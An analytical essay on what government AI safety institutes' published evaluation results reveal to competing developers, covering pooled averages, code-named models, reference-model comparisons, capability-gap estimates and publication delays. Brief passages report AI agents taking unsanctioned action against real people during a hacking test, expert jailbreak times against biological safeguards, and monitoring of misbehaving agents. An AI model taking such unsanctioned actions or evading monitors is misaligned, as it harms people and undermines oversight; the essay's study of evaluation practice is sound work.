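The models in the pool are harder to identify. The pair of Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview is the best match in the table, but three of the combinations come within about a point of 76.2%, and a model's score can vary far more than that between setups. Mythos Preview scored 74.2% in OpenAI's list and about 60% without hints on the public leaderboard. In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57.2 for exploit writing.

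Some of the variation comes from how people count and how they prompt the models. Epoch AI explains that the leaderboard's percentage is the average share of the 16 achievements over several attempts, while Lee and Brumley's main results credit a model with everything it managed in any of three attempts. When Lee and Brumley reminded GPT-5.5 partway through to submit its work and keep going, the number of flaws on which it controlled memory inside the sandbox rose from 13 to 22, but the same reminders cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's number from 16 to 8.

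CAISI's earlier figures are probably the best guide to which models were pooled. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score rose by only three points between CAISI's report on that model and the joint assessment, so the setups were probably similar. If Mythos Preview would still have scored around 57%, it can't have been in a pool of two either, because the other model would have had to score about 95%. That would leave newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5.

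The institutes also said that the American models they tested were publicly available with safeguards switched on. That fits GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 better than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted. OpenAI didn't list an ExploitBench score for Fable 5. But if the institutes pooled Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sol scored 73.5%, as in OpenAI's test, Fable 5 must have scored about 79%, close to Mythos 5's 78%.

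This is still a guess, because it relies on a score from a different setup. But an outsider using only public documents can narrow "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" to a likely pair of companies. If the guess is right, OpenAI and Anthropic could each work out the other's average on The Last Ones by subtraction. For ExploitBench, which is public, the subtraction would add little to what OpenAI had already published.

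Pooling also protects a developer less when the developer lets other people publish named results. Anthropic gave Lee and Brumley access to Mythos Preview under a collaboration agreement. Their paper reports that the model completed 18 of 41 exploits, usually succeeding in two of three attempts at those 18. It also reports that an attempt cost an average of $204 with Mythos Preview and $51 with GPT-5.5. A competitor would learn much more from these results than from an anonymous average of 20.

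### Rules for publishing competitors' data

Statistical offices have a similar problem when they publish totals from business surveys, because any firm can subtract its own sales from the total. The simplest protection is to require a minimum number of contributors, usually at least three, because with only two, each could work out the other's figure exactly. Many offices also use a dominance rule, withholding a total if the largest firm or few firms account for more than a set share of it.

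The p% rule deals more directly with subtraction. The second-largest firm is usually in the best position to estimate the largest firm's figure, so the office checks how close it could get. If T is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the office withholds T when

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

Suppose three firms have sales of 60, 35 and 5. Their total of 100 meets a three-firm minimum for publication. But the second firm can subtract its own 35 and estimate the leader's sales at 65, which is about 8% too high. An office that had set p at 10 would withhold the total, because the estimate is within 10% of the true figure.

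An average of two models fails this test for any value of p, because nothing is left after subtracting both scores. An average of three would pass. If the models reached steps 30, 28.5 and 27, subtracting the two highest scores from the total would leave 27, far more than 10% of 30.

That result is misleading, because the p% rule assumes that a firm knows nothing about the smaller contributions except that they aren't negative. The Last Ones has only 32 steps, so the developer of the second model could subtract 28.5 from the total and know that each of the other two had scored between 25 and 32. The pq rule, a stricter version for cases where competitors already know roughly what the others contributed, would suit test scores better.

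The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission once had an antitrust "safety zone" for hospitals and other health care providers that exchanged data on prices and wages. *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care* (1996) said the agencies wouldn't normally challenge an exchange if a third party ran the survey and the data were more than three months old. Each statistic also had to include at least five providers, with none accounting for more than 25% of it, and the results couldn't allow anyone to identify a particular provider's figures. Lawyers in other industries came to use these conditions as a rule of thumb.

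The safety zone ended in 2023, when the Justice Department withdrew the statements in February and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. A senior Justice Department official argued at the time that machine learning and pricing algorithms can make older data more valuable to competitors than the authorities had assumed.

The safety zone was meant for companies that might use shared data to fix prices or wages, and the statistical rules mainly protect information that firms provide in confidence. Neither was written for a government publishing its own test results, but by their standards the aggregation in the Kimi K3 report probably gave little protection. A pool of two companies would have had three too few contributors, and each would have supplied about half of the total. Even four models from four companies would have been too few. If GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models, it had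 been on general sale for only two weeks.

The institutes wanted to show how far Kimi K3 was behind the best models, which very few companies make. Meeting the old antitrust standard would have hidden much of that gap. If the institutes had added three weaker models from other American companies that reached step 15 on average, the five-model average would have been 20.4, and Kimi K3's average of 17 would have looked close to the American frontier.

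Reporting only that each of the leading models had passed step 25 on average would have protected the American companies better. Readers would still have seen that Kimi K3 was well behind, but nobody could have worked out individual results by subtracting from a published average.

### Models without names

UK AISI's first published test results, in May 2024, covered five models from major labs and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow instead of naming them (UK AISI, 2024). Several could solve hacking challenges meant for high-school students but struggled with university-level ones. Two could complete short agent tasks, such as simple software engineering problems. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that it was not known which models had been tested or whether the institute had been given the latest versions.

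AISI's *Fourth progress report* narrowed the possibilities by describing the exercise as a test of publicly available frontier models in April 2024. Only a few companies had such models at the time, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. A reader who correctly guessed the five models would still have 120 ways of matching them to the colours. Recognising one model would leave 24, and recognising two would leave six.

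Because the models were public, a competitor could have run them on similar tasks and looked for the same pattern of successes and failures. It couldn't have repeated the chemistry and biology test, which used more than 600 private questions. But once it had matched a colour to a model on one test, it could have picked out that model's results on the others. The colours probably did more to stop newspapers from ranking the companies than to keep secrets from a determined rival.

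In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, UK AISI wrote, "We do not label specific models or companies." It said it wanted to show general trends, not compare developers. But many of its charts plot scores against each model's first release date, which developers announce. A point in mid-September 2024, for example, would very probably be OpenAI's o1-preview. Release dates are less useful for identifying models when several companies release them in the same week.

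The dates identify a model more reliably than the exact version tested. UK AISI said it used a model's first release date even when it tested a later checkpoint, as it did for some models released before 2025. A competitor could therefore identify the right model but wrongly credit its original version with abilities the developer added later.

Several charts have a line for the best result so far, which rises only when a model beats every earlier one. The line leaves out any model that never set a record, so a company that was always slightly behind is completely hidden. Readers can still see when the leader took the lead and by how much. Rivals are usually most interested in the leader, whose results these charts protect least.

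Leaving out the names made even less difference where UK AISI had used other organisations' data. It estimated the gap between open and closed models from results by METR and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which both publish scores for named models that a reader could look up.

Anonymity hid more in the results on safeguards. UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of biological misuse requests for the first system, and more than seven hours for the second, which UK AISI called Model B. UK AISI didn't give exact release dates, but it did mention OpenAI's safety training and Anthropic's monitoring as examples of recent improvements, so a reader might suspect that one of those companies made Model B. The reader has no good way to tell which, and has even less information about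 the identity of the weaker system. Naming the weaker system would have helped attackers as well as competitors.

Other findings are useful to a rival whichever model they came from. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one unnamed leading model, changing its command-line tool, its instructions and the way it handled long tasks. The model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by almost ten percentage points. UK AISI's best scaffold could reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. A developer could try similar changes on its own agents without knowing which model UK AISI had used.

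## What do comparisons with reference models give away?

A test score means little on its own, so evaluators run other models on the same tests. US AISI and UK AISI called these reference models. In their 2024 report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they explained that they wanted to judge its potential impact given the similar models already available. People had been using GPT-4o and the older Sonnet for months. If the new model was no better at hacking than those two, releasing it would probably give criminals little they didn't already have.

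A comparison can disclose less than a score does. US AISI found that any difference between the upgraded Sonnet and the best reference models on Cybench was smaller than its measurement error. If it had published only that finding, officials would still have had their main answer. But a rival could have roughly worked out Sonnet's score by running o1-preview, one of the reference models, on Cybench, because the test is public and the model was on sale. If the test had been private, the rival would have learned only that the two models were about equal.

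Comparing a model with a reference model can help competitors, because they can use the reference model as a stand-in. CAISI described GLM-5.2 as similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. GLM-5.2 is free to download, so nobody needs a stand-in for it. But if CAISI had written the same about an unreleased model, competitors could have tried Opus 4.6 on their own tasks to get a rough idea of what the new model could do.

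A comparison reveals less when the tested model is clearly ahead. OpenAI would have learned from "better than any available model" that it was behind Mythos Preview, but not how far behind. Ratios also hide the underlying rates. NIST (2025) reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading party narratives as the American ones, which could have meant 8% against 2% or 80% against 20%.

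In practice, the institutes have usually printed the reference models' scores too, which gives readers several profiles in one report.

### The reference models' own profiles

A developer's models can appear in an evaluation's results without the developer taking part. For the Sonnet report, the institutes used the publicly available versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. For the o1 report, they used the upgraded Sonnet through Amazon's cloud service. They shared early findings with the developer of the model under test, but they don't mention sharing them with the reference models' developers. OpenAI's models got a detailed government profile because Anthropic had agreed to testing, and a month later the reverse happened.

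CAISI's reports on Chinese models contain even more about American models. Its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro includes Opus 4.6, and its July report on GLM-5.2 includes Opus 4.8. Together, the two reports show how Anthropic's models changed between those versions.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 (May) | Opus 4.8 (July) | GPT-5.5 (July) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PortBench (software, private) | 60 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
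| SWE-bench Verified (software, public) | 79 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| FrontierScience | 72 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

Opus 4.8 was much better than Opus 4.6 at fixing problems in public software projects, but hardly better at rewriting programs in another language. An analyst at OpenAI could see that GPT-5.5 still led by about 17 points at rewriting programs. Opus 4.8's PortBench score has a four-point margin of error, so a small improvement might not show in the table. The hacking scores are harder to compare because CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models in July, but its May report doesn't mention doing so for Opus 4.6.

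GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro appear in both reports, and their scores match to the nearest percentage point on every shared benchmark. CAISI probably reused its May results. The match makes the two tables easier to combine, but it isn't evidence that rerunning the benchmarks would produce the same scores.

### Linking one report to another

Readers can also use a shared model to compare two models that never appeared in the same table. UK AISI and CAISI put Kimi K3 eight points above GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test. In CAISI's own report, Opus 4.8 was about 17 points above GLM-5.2. That would put Kimi K3 about nine points below Opus 4.8. The estimate is rough because GLM-5.2's score differed by almost three points between the reports, but it still suggests that Moonshot's claim to have beaten Opus 4.8 didn't hold for writing exploits.

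The 2024 reports allow a test of this method, because the o1 report also compares o1 with the upgraded Sonnet directly. Suppose it had left Sonnet out. An analyst could have estimated o1's lead through any model in both reports:

o1's lead over Sonnet ≈ (o1 − shared model, in December) − (Sonnet − shared model, in November)

On Cybench, the upgraded Sonnet succeeded in 26.5% of its attempts in November, 0.7 percentage points more than o1-preview. In December, o1 succeeded in 34.5%, 8.7 points more than o1-preview. Subtracting the first gap from the second gives o1 an estimated lead of 8 points over the upgraded Sonnet. Using the older Sonnet as the reference model instead gives 7.1 points, and using GPT-4o gives 6. The actual lead in December was 4.7 points, so all three estimates were right that o1 was better but overstated its lead.

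Both reports used the same 40 tasks, ten attempts and limit of 100 messages, but the upgraded Sonnet scored 3.3 points higher in the later one. Between the reports, the institutes adapted their agents to o1 and replaced the pre-release version of Sonnet with the one on sale. Either change, or luck, could have raised Sonnet's score.

MLAgentBench, which tests the ability to improve machine-learning models, is a harder case because US AISI changed the time and message limits. The table shows o1's estimated lead over the upgraded Sonnet, in percentage points.

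| Shared model | Using the printed averages | Using only the eight tasks listed in both reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older Sonnet | 7 ahead | 4 ahead |
| GPT-4o | 11 behind | 3 behind |
| None (direct comparison in December) | 1 behind | 1 behind |

The printed averages lead to contradictory conclusions, partly because the November average includes a ninth task. The Sonnet report also seems to contain a mistake. It lists GPT-4o's average as 22.5%, but the nine task scores average 34.4%. An analyst would have got much closer to the truth by recalculating the averages from the eight shared tasks.

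To link two reports through a shared model, both need to use the same tasks and the same version of that model. The scaffold and budget should also be the same, or any change in them should move every model's score by about the same amount. On the eight shared MLAgentBench tasks, the scores of the three models that appear in both reports fell by 7 to 14 points, which was similar enough for a rough estimate.

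Comparing raw scores across reports is riskier without a shared reference model to link them. In November, the upgraded Sonnet solved 36% of UK AISI's 14 apprentice-level hacking tasks. In December's results section, o1 also scored 36%, but UK AISI was by then counting 13 tasks at that level and Sonnet's score had become 46%, so the two models weren't tied. Most of UK AISI's hacking tasks are private, so an outsider would have had trouble working out what had changed.

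### Could a rival correct for the institutes' warnings?

The institutes warned readers not to use the 2024 reports to rank models. They wrote that their comparison "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities" and wasn't suitable for choosing a model for real work. They had tuned their agents to work particularly well with the two Sonnets, and had given every model the same number of attempts and messages even though some cost more to run.

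The tuning made sense for a safety test. The institutes wanted to know whether the upgraded Sonnet was significantly more capable than existing models at tasks that could cause harm, and they would rather overestimate its lead than miss one. For a reader at OpenAI, it also meant that the company's models might look worse than they were. The margins of error don't help, because they don't account for how the results might change with a different agent.

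Giving both models the same number of attempts can also favour one of them. On MLAgentBench in December, the upgraded Sonnet averaged 48.6% and o1 47.7%. When US AISI took each model's best result from ten attempts at each task, o1 got 81% and Sonnet 72.5%. The margins of error are wide, but a customer who could make ten attempts at each task might reasonably have preferred o1.

OpenAI could correct for some of this. It knew how to get good results from its own models, so it could rerun them on Cybench with a better agent and replace the institutes' figures. Once Anthropic had released the upgraded Sonnet, OpenAI could buy access and tune an agent for that too. But it would then be relying on its own tests, with the government's table as only a starting point.

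The correction is much less reliable for a model that a rival can't use. The rival could run V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified with its own scaffold and adjust Mythos Preview's 89.6% by the difference between its result and CAISI's 73.6%. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', so a correction may well be needed. But if the rival's scaffold added 12 points to V4 Pro's score, the same adjustment would put Mythos Preview above 100%. The rival would also have to assume that a better scaffold helps both models equally, and the 2024 warning gives it good reason to doubt that. It couldn't make this adjustment for PortBench scores at all.

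CAISI has dealt with part of the budget problem. In its 2026 reports, it gave models the same basic agent and limited most agent tasks by weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Unique input counts each piece of text once, while total input counts it again every time the model rereads it. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens and reads 200,000 unique tokens, or 10 million counting rereading, would use 346,000 weighted tokens.

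Two models can still cost different amounts to run on the same budget. At the prices in the V4 Pro report, that run would cost about $0.84 with V4 Pro and $1.34 with GPT-5.4 mini, assuming each company charges its lower rate for all the reread text. A competitor interested in value for money would need to do this calculation itself.

### Turning a comparison into months

A government can also express a comparison as a capability gap, meaning how many months earlier a leading model reached a trailing model's current level.

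To get its figure of about eight months for V4 Pro, CAISI plotted its composite scores against release dates and fitted a straight line through each country's frontier models, those that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. If the American line is a + b × time, a Chinese model with score E, released at time t, has a gap of

gap = t − (E − a) / b

The fraction gives the date when the American line reached the Chinese model's score.

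CAISI shows the line only on a chart, but a reader can roughly estimate its slope. V4 Pro scored 460 points lower than GPT-5.5, which came out the same month. If GPT-5.5 was on the line, an eight-month gap means the line rises by about 57 points a month. On CAISI's scale, that is a 39% monthly increase in the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro's margin of error, 28 points, would then equal about half a month either way, not counting any uncertainty about the line itself.

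UK AISI used a simpler method in July 2026. It looked for leading closed models that roughly matched each open-weight model, then counted the months between their release dates. On its 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, and V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI therefore reported a gap of four to seven months. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

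That summary overstates V4 Pro's ability. On The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't one of the leading models at hacking even when it came out. So V4 Pro was probably more than seven months behind the leading models on that test.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference between CAISI's eight-month estimate and UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from the choice of subjects. CAISI's figure for V4 Pro covers five subjects, while UK AISI tested only hacking. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gave a separate estimate for hacking. It found GLM-5.2 similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall, a gap of about six months, but similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, a gap of about four months. UK AISI had also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on its short tasks. The two institutes used different tests and methods, so their agreement is fairly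 good evidence that the four-month figure is right for short hacking tasks.

The estimated gap also depends on which reference model is chosen as the match. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed UK AISI's study in *Import AI 465* and placed V4 Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on the short tasks, which would make the gap five to eight months. UK AISI chose the newer model, Opus 4.5, while CAISI's overall estimate matches the older one, GPT-5.

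Longer tests can show longer gaps between models. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model UK AISI tested, and it kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it got stuck. If the test had ended there, UK AISI might have reported a four-month gap on it as well.

Better elicitation of the open-weight models would shorten the gap UK AISI reported. The choice of benchmarks can matter even more, since the ones DeepSeek chose implied a gap of only about two months.

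In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later estimate published by Epoch AI, Barry found that GLM-5.3 was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That gap is at the top of UK AISI's range, even though GLM-5.3 was newer than GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's use of different benchmarks may fully explain this.

Another possible reason is that closed models improved in jumps. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, were far ahead of earlier models at hacking. An open-weight model better than Opus 4.6 but behind those two would still match February's best models, and each month without a better open model would add a month to the gap. The gap would be a little over six months for a model released in mid-August, as GLM-5.3 was.

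Whether the comparison includes restricted models also matters. CAISI's chart for V4 Pro covers only publicly released models. Its later chart for GLM-5.2 doesn't have that limit, and the report includes scores for Mythos Preview. A buyer probably cares more about the gap with models on sale, while a foreign government may want to know about the restricted ones too.

### What readers can do with the number

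UK AISI treats the gap as the time defenders have to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities in a model without the same safeguards. An American developer could use the same figure to estimate how long it can charge a high price before customers have a cheaper alternative. A Chinese developer could advertise a short gap to customers or investors, or use a long one to argue for more computing power.

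Officials can also take too much comfort from a single average for a whole country. According to Axios, estimates that China was six to 12 months behind had reassured American AI leaders and policymakers until Kimi K3 came out. Such an average wouldn't have shown that a Chinese model could lead in front-end coding while remaining well behind in hacking.

Clark used UK AISI's figures to argue that the gap between models that companies can control and models that anyone can run is shrinking. He also suggested that open-weight models do worse on long tasks because they generalise less well than closed ones. Here, someone at a rival company was using a profile to guess at a competitor's weakness. The study doesn't settle whether he is right, because it doesn't show why the models got stuck.

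A shorter gap in months doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Three months earlier, UK AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At that slower rate, the 2025 gap of six to ten months comes to 1.7 to 2.4 times, so the open-weight models wouldn't have narrowed the gap by this measure. If progress was already at the faster rate throughout 2025, the old gap was 2.4 to 4.4 times and they did narrow it.

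The figures in months reveal little about the American models used for comparison, but the matches they are based on reveal a bit more. GLM-5.2 did about as well as both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four difficulty levels, so Anthropic and OpenAI could infer that their February models had been about equal on UK AISI's short hacking tasks. Both companies were already selling stronger models by the time they could read this.

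## How much does a delay before publication protect?

A government can limit what rivals learn by publishing its results later. So far, the institutes have published quickly. The table gives the publication lag, which is the time between a model's announcement or release and the government report on it.

| Model | Announced or released | Report published | Lag in days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 22 Oct 2024 | 19 Nov 2024 | 28 |
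| o1 | 5 Dec 2024 | 18 Dec 2024 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 Apr 2026 | By 14 Apr 2026 | 7 at most |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 7 Apr 2026 | 13 May 2026 | 36 |
| GPT-5.5 | Second half of Apr 2026 | 28 Apr to 5 May 2026 | About 20 at most |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Apr 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 30 at most |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 |
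| GLM-5.3 | 14 Aug 2026 | Sept 2026 | 18 to 47 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | 2 Dec 2026 | 23 |

Some of these dates are approximate. UK AISI's list of posts places its GPT-5.5 report between two others, dated 28 April and 5 May, and Digital Today gives only the month of DeepSeek V4 Pro's release. CAISI's first DeepSeek report isn't in the table because it covered three models of different ages, including V3.1. All the lags are much shorter than the three months that the old American antitrust safety zone required.

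The developer of the tested model doesn't have to wait for publication to see the findings. US AISI and UK AISI shared their 2024 findings with the developers before release, so Anthropic had at least four weeks to study how its model compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, while OpenAI apparently hadn't seen the comparison. A longer delay would have protected Anthropic partly to OpenAI's detriment, by extending that head start.

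### What rivals can find out anyway

A delay protects a fact only while rivals have no other way to learn it. Before a launch, they may not know the model exists. If the institutes had published their Sonnet findings as soon as Anthropic had them, OpenAI would have learned that a new model was coming and roughly how good it was. It could have brought forward a launch of its own. Waiting for the release prevented this, and the public lost little because hardly anyone could use the model yet.

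After the launch, how long a fact stays protected depends on what it is.

| What a rival wants to know | When it can find out without the government |
| --- | --- |
| That the model exists, and roughly how good its developer says it is | At the announcement |
| How good it is at programming, mathematics or office work | Within days of going on general sale |
| How good an open-weight model is at hacking | Once the weights are out |
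| How good a closed model is at hacking with its safeguards off | Only if the developer or a partner publishes results |
| How it scores on a government's private tasks | Never on the same tasks, though the rival can build similar ones |
| What a restricted model can do | When a similar model goes on sale, and then only where safeguards allow |

The announcement date matters so little in the last case because announcing a restricted model doesn't give most outsiders access to it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, but most outsiders still couldn't test it the next day. The company put Fable 5 on general release on 9 June, 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

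Even the general release of Fable 5 didn't let rivals repeat the government's hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but sends certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. A competitor that ran a hacking benchmark on Fable 5 could have measured Opus 4.8 instead. The error could be large, since Mythos 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench, according to results OpenAI listed in July.

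OpenAI's list also shows that a developer's restricted results can become public without a government report. But ExploitBench is a public benchmark, whereas only UK AISI could have produced a score for Mythos 5 on its own private ranges.

Some findings go out of date because the developer improves the model. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview couldn't finish the Cooling Tower range, but a newer checkpoint finished it about a month later. Methods probably last longer. The biology tools that US AISI described in 2024 would have been nearly as easy to copy a year later.

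### How quickly results go out of date

UK AISI has measured how fast the best models are improving at hacking. Using a set of short hacking tasks, it works out the longest task each model can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the most capable models at each date.

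UK AISI's doubling times of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026 come from such curves. The February figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The human times are the weakest part, because UK AISI had timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

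Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and UK AISI said it was unclear whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

If the doubling time is T, the length of task that the best models can handle grows during a delay d by a factor of

2^(d / T)

If the length of tasks the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 3% in a week, 16% in 30 days and 55% in 90 days. After 180 days, it is 2.4 times as long. If it doubles every eight months, it grows by 9% in 30 days and 67% in 180. UK AISI warns that its curve isn't a forecast, and these figures are only a rough guide to how fast a hacking result goes out of date.

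By this measure, most of the lags in the table are too short to make a result out of date. They are also short compared with the four-to-eight-month lead that CAISI and UK AISI estimated American developers have over Chinese ones. A Chinese developer that reads an American model's score 30 days late still has most of that gap to close, so the score remains a useful target.

The leading American companies are much closer together. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a 30-day delay could be longer than the gap between them. But a company whose competing model is weeks from launch has already finished most of the training, so it can use the result to adjust the launch but probably not the model.

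Developers also replace their own models quickly. GPT-5.5 came out about two months after GPT-5.4, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 59 days after GLM-5.2. Anthropic released its first public Mythos-class model in June and had reached version 5.2 by November.

UK AISI's doubling-time estimate went out of date in the same way. The institute made the 4.7-month estimate internally in February and discussed it in a post that Shah's article dates to 13 May. By then, two new models had exceeded the trend.

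### Learning a result 30 or 180 days earlier

Suppose an institute finds on 1 April that company A's restricted model can complete a private cyber range. Company B's best model gets stuck halfway through. B plans to begin the last stage of training its next model on 15 June and to launch it on 1 September.

If the institute publishes at once, B has 75 days before that stage begins. It can build practice networks, move engineers from other projects and set aside computing power to train the model on long attacks. A 30-day delay leaves B with 45 days, in which it would probably build fewer practice networks but could still change the training.

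If the institute waits 180 days, it publishes on 28 September, when B's model has been on sale for four weeks. B can still give the model a bigger token budget, improve its scaffold or cut its price, but any change to the training has to wait for the next model.

The 180-day delay would therefore give real protection to A, while the 30-day delay would mostly inconvenience B. A short delay could still protect A if it happened to cover one of B's deadlines. If B had planned to start the last stage of training on 20 April, publishing on 1 May would have kept the result out of that stage. An institute is unlikely to know its readers' training schedules well enough to arrange this.

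The example also assumes that B learns nothing from anyone else. If A had announced in April that its model could attack whole networks, B might have started work on the problem anyway, and a delay would have protected only the independent confirmation and the details.

Developers can react to a competitor's model well before a government reports on it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking benchmarks, ExploitBench and CyberGym. On 17 August, three days after the model's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with such skills. CAISI's assessment came out in September, so delaying it further would not have slowed OpenAI's response.

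### What defenders and buyers lose

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 shows how quickly a report can go out of date. CAISI finished the assessment on 8 July, and NIST published it on 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, so the report covered the company's latest model for four weeks. With a 90-day lag, the report would have come out on 14 September, a month after GLM-5.3, and companies choosing a model would have been reading about Z.ai's previous one.

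Even a promptly published report may not cover the newest version of a model. UK AISI's first report on Mythos Preview came out within a week and still described an early checkpoint, and US AISI and UK AISI limited their claims about o1 to the version they had tested. A delay makes this problem worse unless the testers use the time to test the newer version.

Defenders stand to lose more from a delay than buyers do. UK AISI estimated that defenders have four to seven months before open-weight models catch up. A 30-day delay uses up between a seventh and a quarter of that time, and a 180-day delay could use up all of it. If the gap is four months, defenders would read a report delayed by 180 days about two months after the release of an open-weight model with the same skills.

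An institute could reduce the harm from a delay by warning people immediately and publishing the scores later. Much of UK AISI's advice in its first Mythos Preview report didn't depend on exact scores. AISI told organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep thorough logs, and it referred them to a government scheme called Cyber Essentials. But a security manager would probably find it easier to get money for this work with a test result than with a general warning.

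Some delays have nothing to do with protecting developers. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people during one of its hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations in response and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights during the pause, two weeks after the model's launch. UK AISI's blog listed no assessment of GLM-5.3 through the end of October, although CAISI and Japan's institute tested it.

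Limited access can cause delays too. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that UK AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model for the first time. Without early access, an institute can't start testing until the model launches, and it may have to wait longer if the model is restricted.

### Kimi K3 and Mythos 5.2

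Kimi K3 was a good case for publishing quickly because Moonshot, its developer, couldn't take back the weights once people had downloaded them. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment seven days after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. That gave companies and governments a few days to read about the model's hacking ability and weak safeguards before anyone could download the weights.

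Because it was published so quickly, the report was less thorough, and its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability had a wider margin of error than its estimates for the other models. Waiting a few more weeks would have allowed more tests, but it would have protected Moonshot very little, because competitors could soon download the model and test it themselves. A delay might have done more to protect the American developers, whose models the institutes had run with safeguards off.

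Rivals gained more from the report in the case of Mythos 5.2, and had less chance of getting the information elsewhere. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced both versions on 9 November. They share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) followed 23 days later. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reported that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

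Holding UK AISI's results until Fable 5.2 launched on 9 November kept Anthropic's plans private. Waiting another 23 days, until 2 December, protected very little. Most competitors still couldn't test the model without its safeguards, so the results were about as new to them then as they would have been at launch. During those 23 days, businesses could use the model but didn't have the findings on how well monitoring software can catch misbehaving agents.

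Other results in the same report may have been older. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that UK AISI had been tracking these properties in pre-deployment tests since publishing an earlier report in May. The December results included GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI had already written about on 28 September for a different evaluation. If UK AISI ran both sets of tests at about the same time, it held the December results for GPT-6 Astra for more than two months. Collecting results into an occasional report can therefore delay some of them much more than others.

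UK AISI identified the newest model in its results only by the code name DERWENT, and 凤凰网科技 reported that the institute hadn't disclosed whose it was. If DERWENT was still unreleased, UK AISI had published a result before the launch and relied on the code name to protect the developer. That protection could weaken after the launch, because rivals could then compare the named model with DERWENT's results.

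## What is left out, and who decides?

Institutes limit what readers learn by using code names and delaying publication, and they leave some findings out altogether. US AISI and UK AISI both assessed the biology skills of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In their 2024 report on the model, US AISI published its scores, but UK AISI wrote that it was not publishing its findings "at this time".

UK AISI most likely withheld the scores because some results could have helped people with dangerous plans choose a model. US AISI ran less of that risk because it used LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about ordinary laboratory work. UK AISI probably wasn't protecting Anthropic's commercial secrets, because the same report described hacking tasks that Sonnet failed and where it got stuck. It also didn't need to withhold the scores to keep its questions private, since it published scores for private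 hacking tasks.

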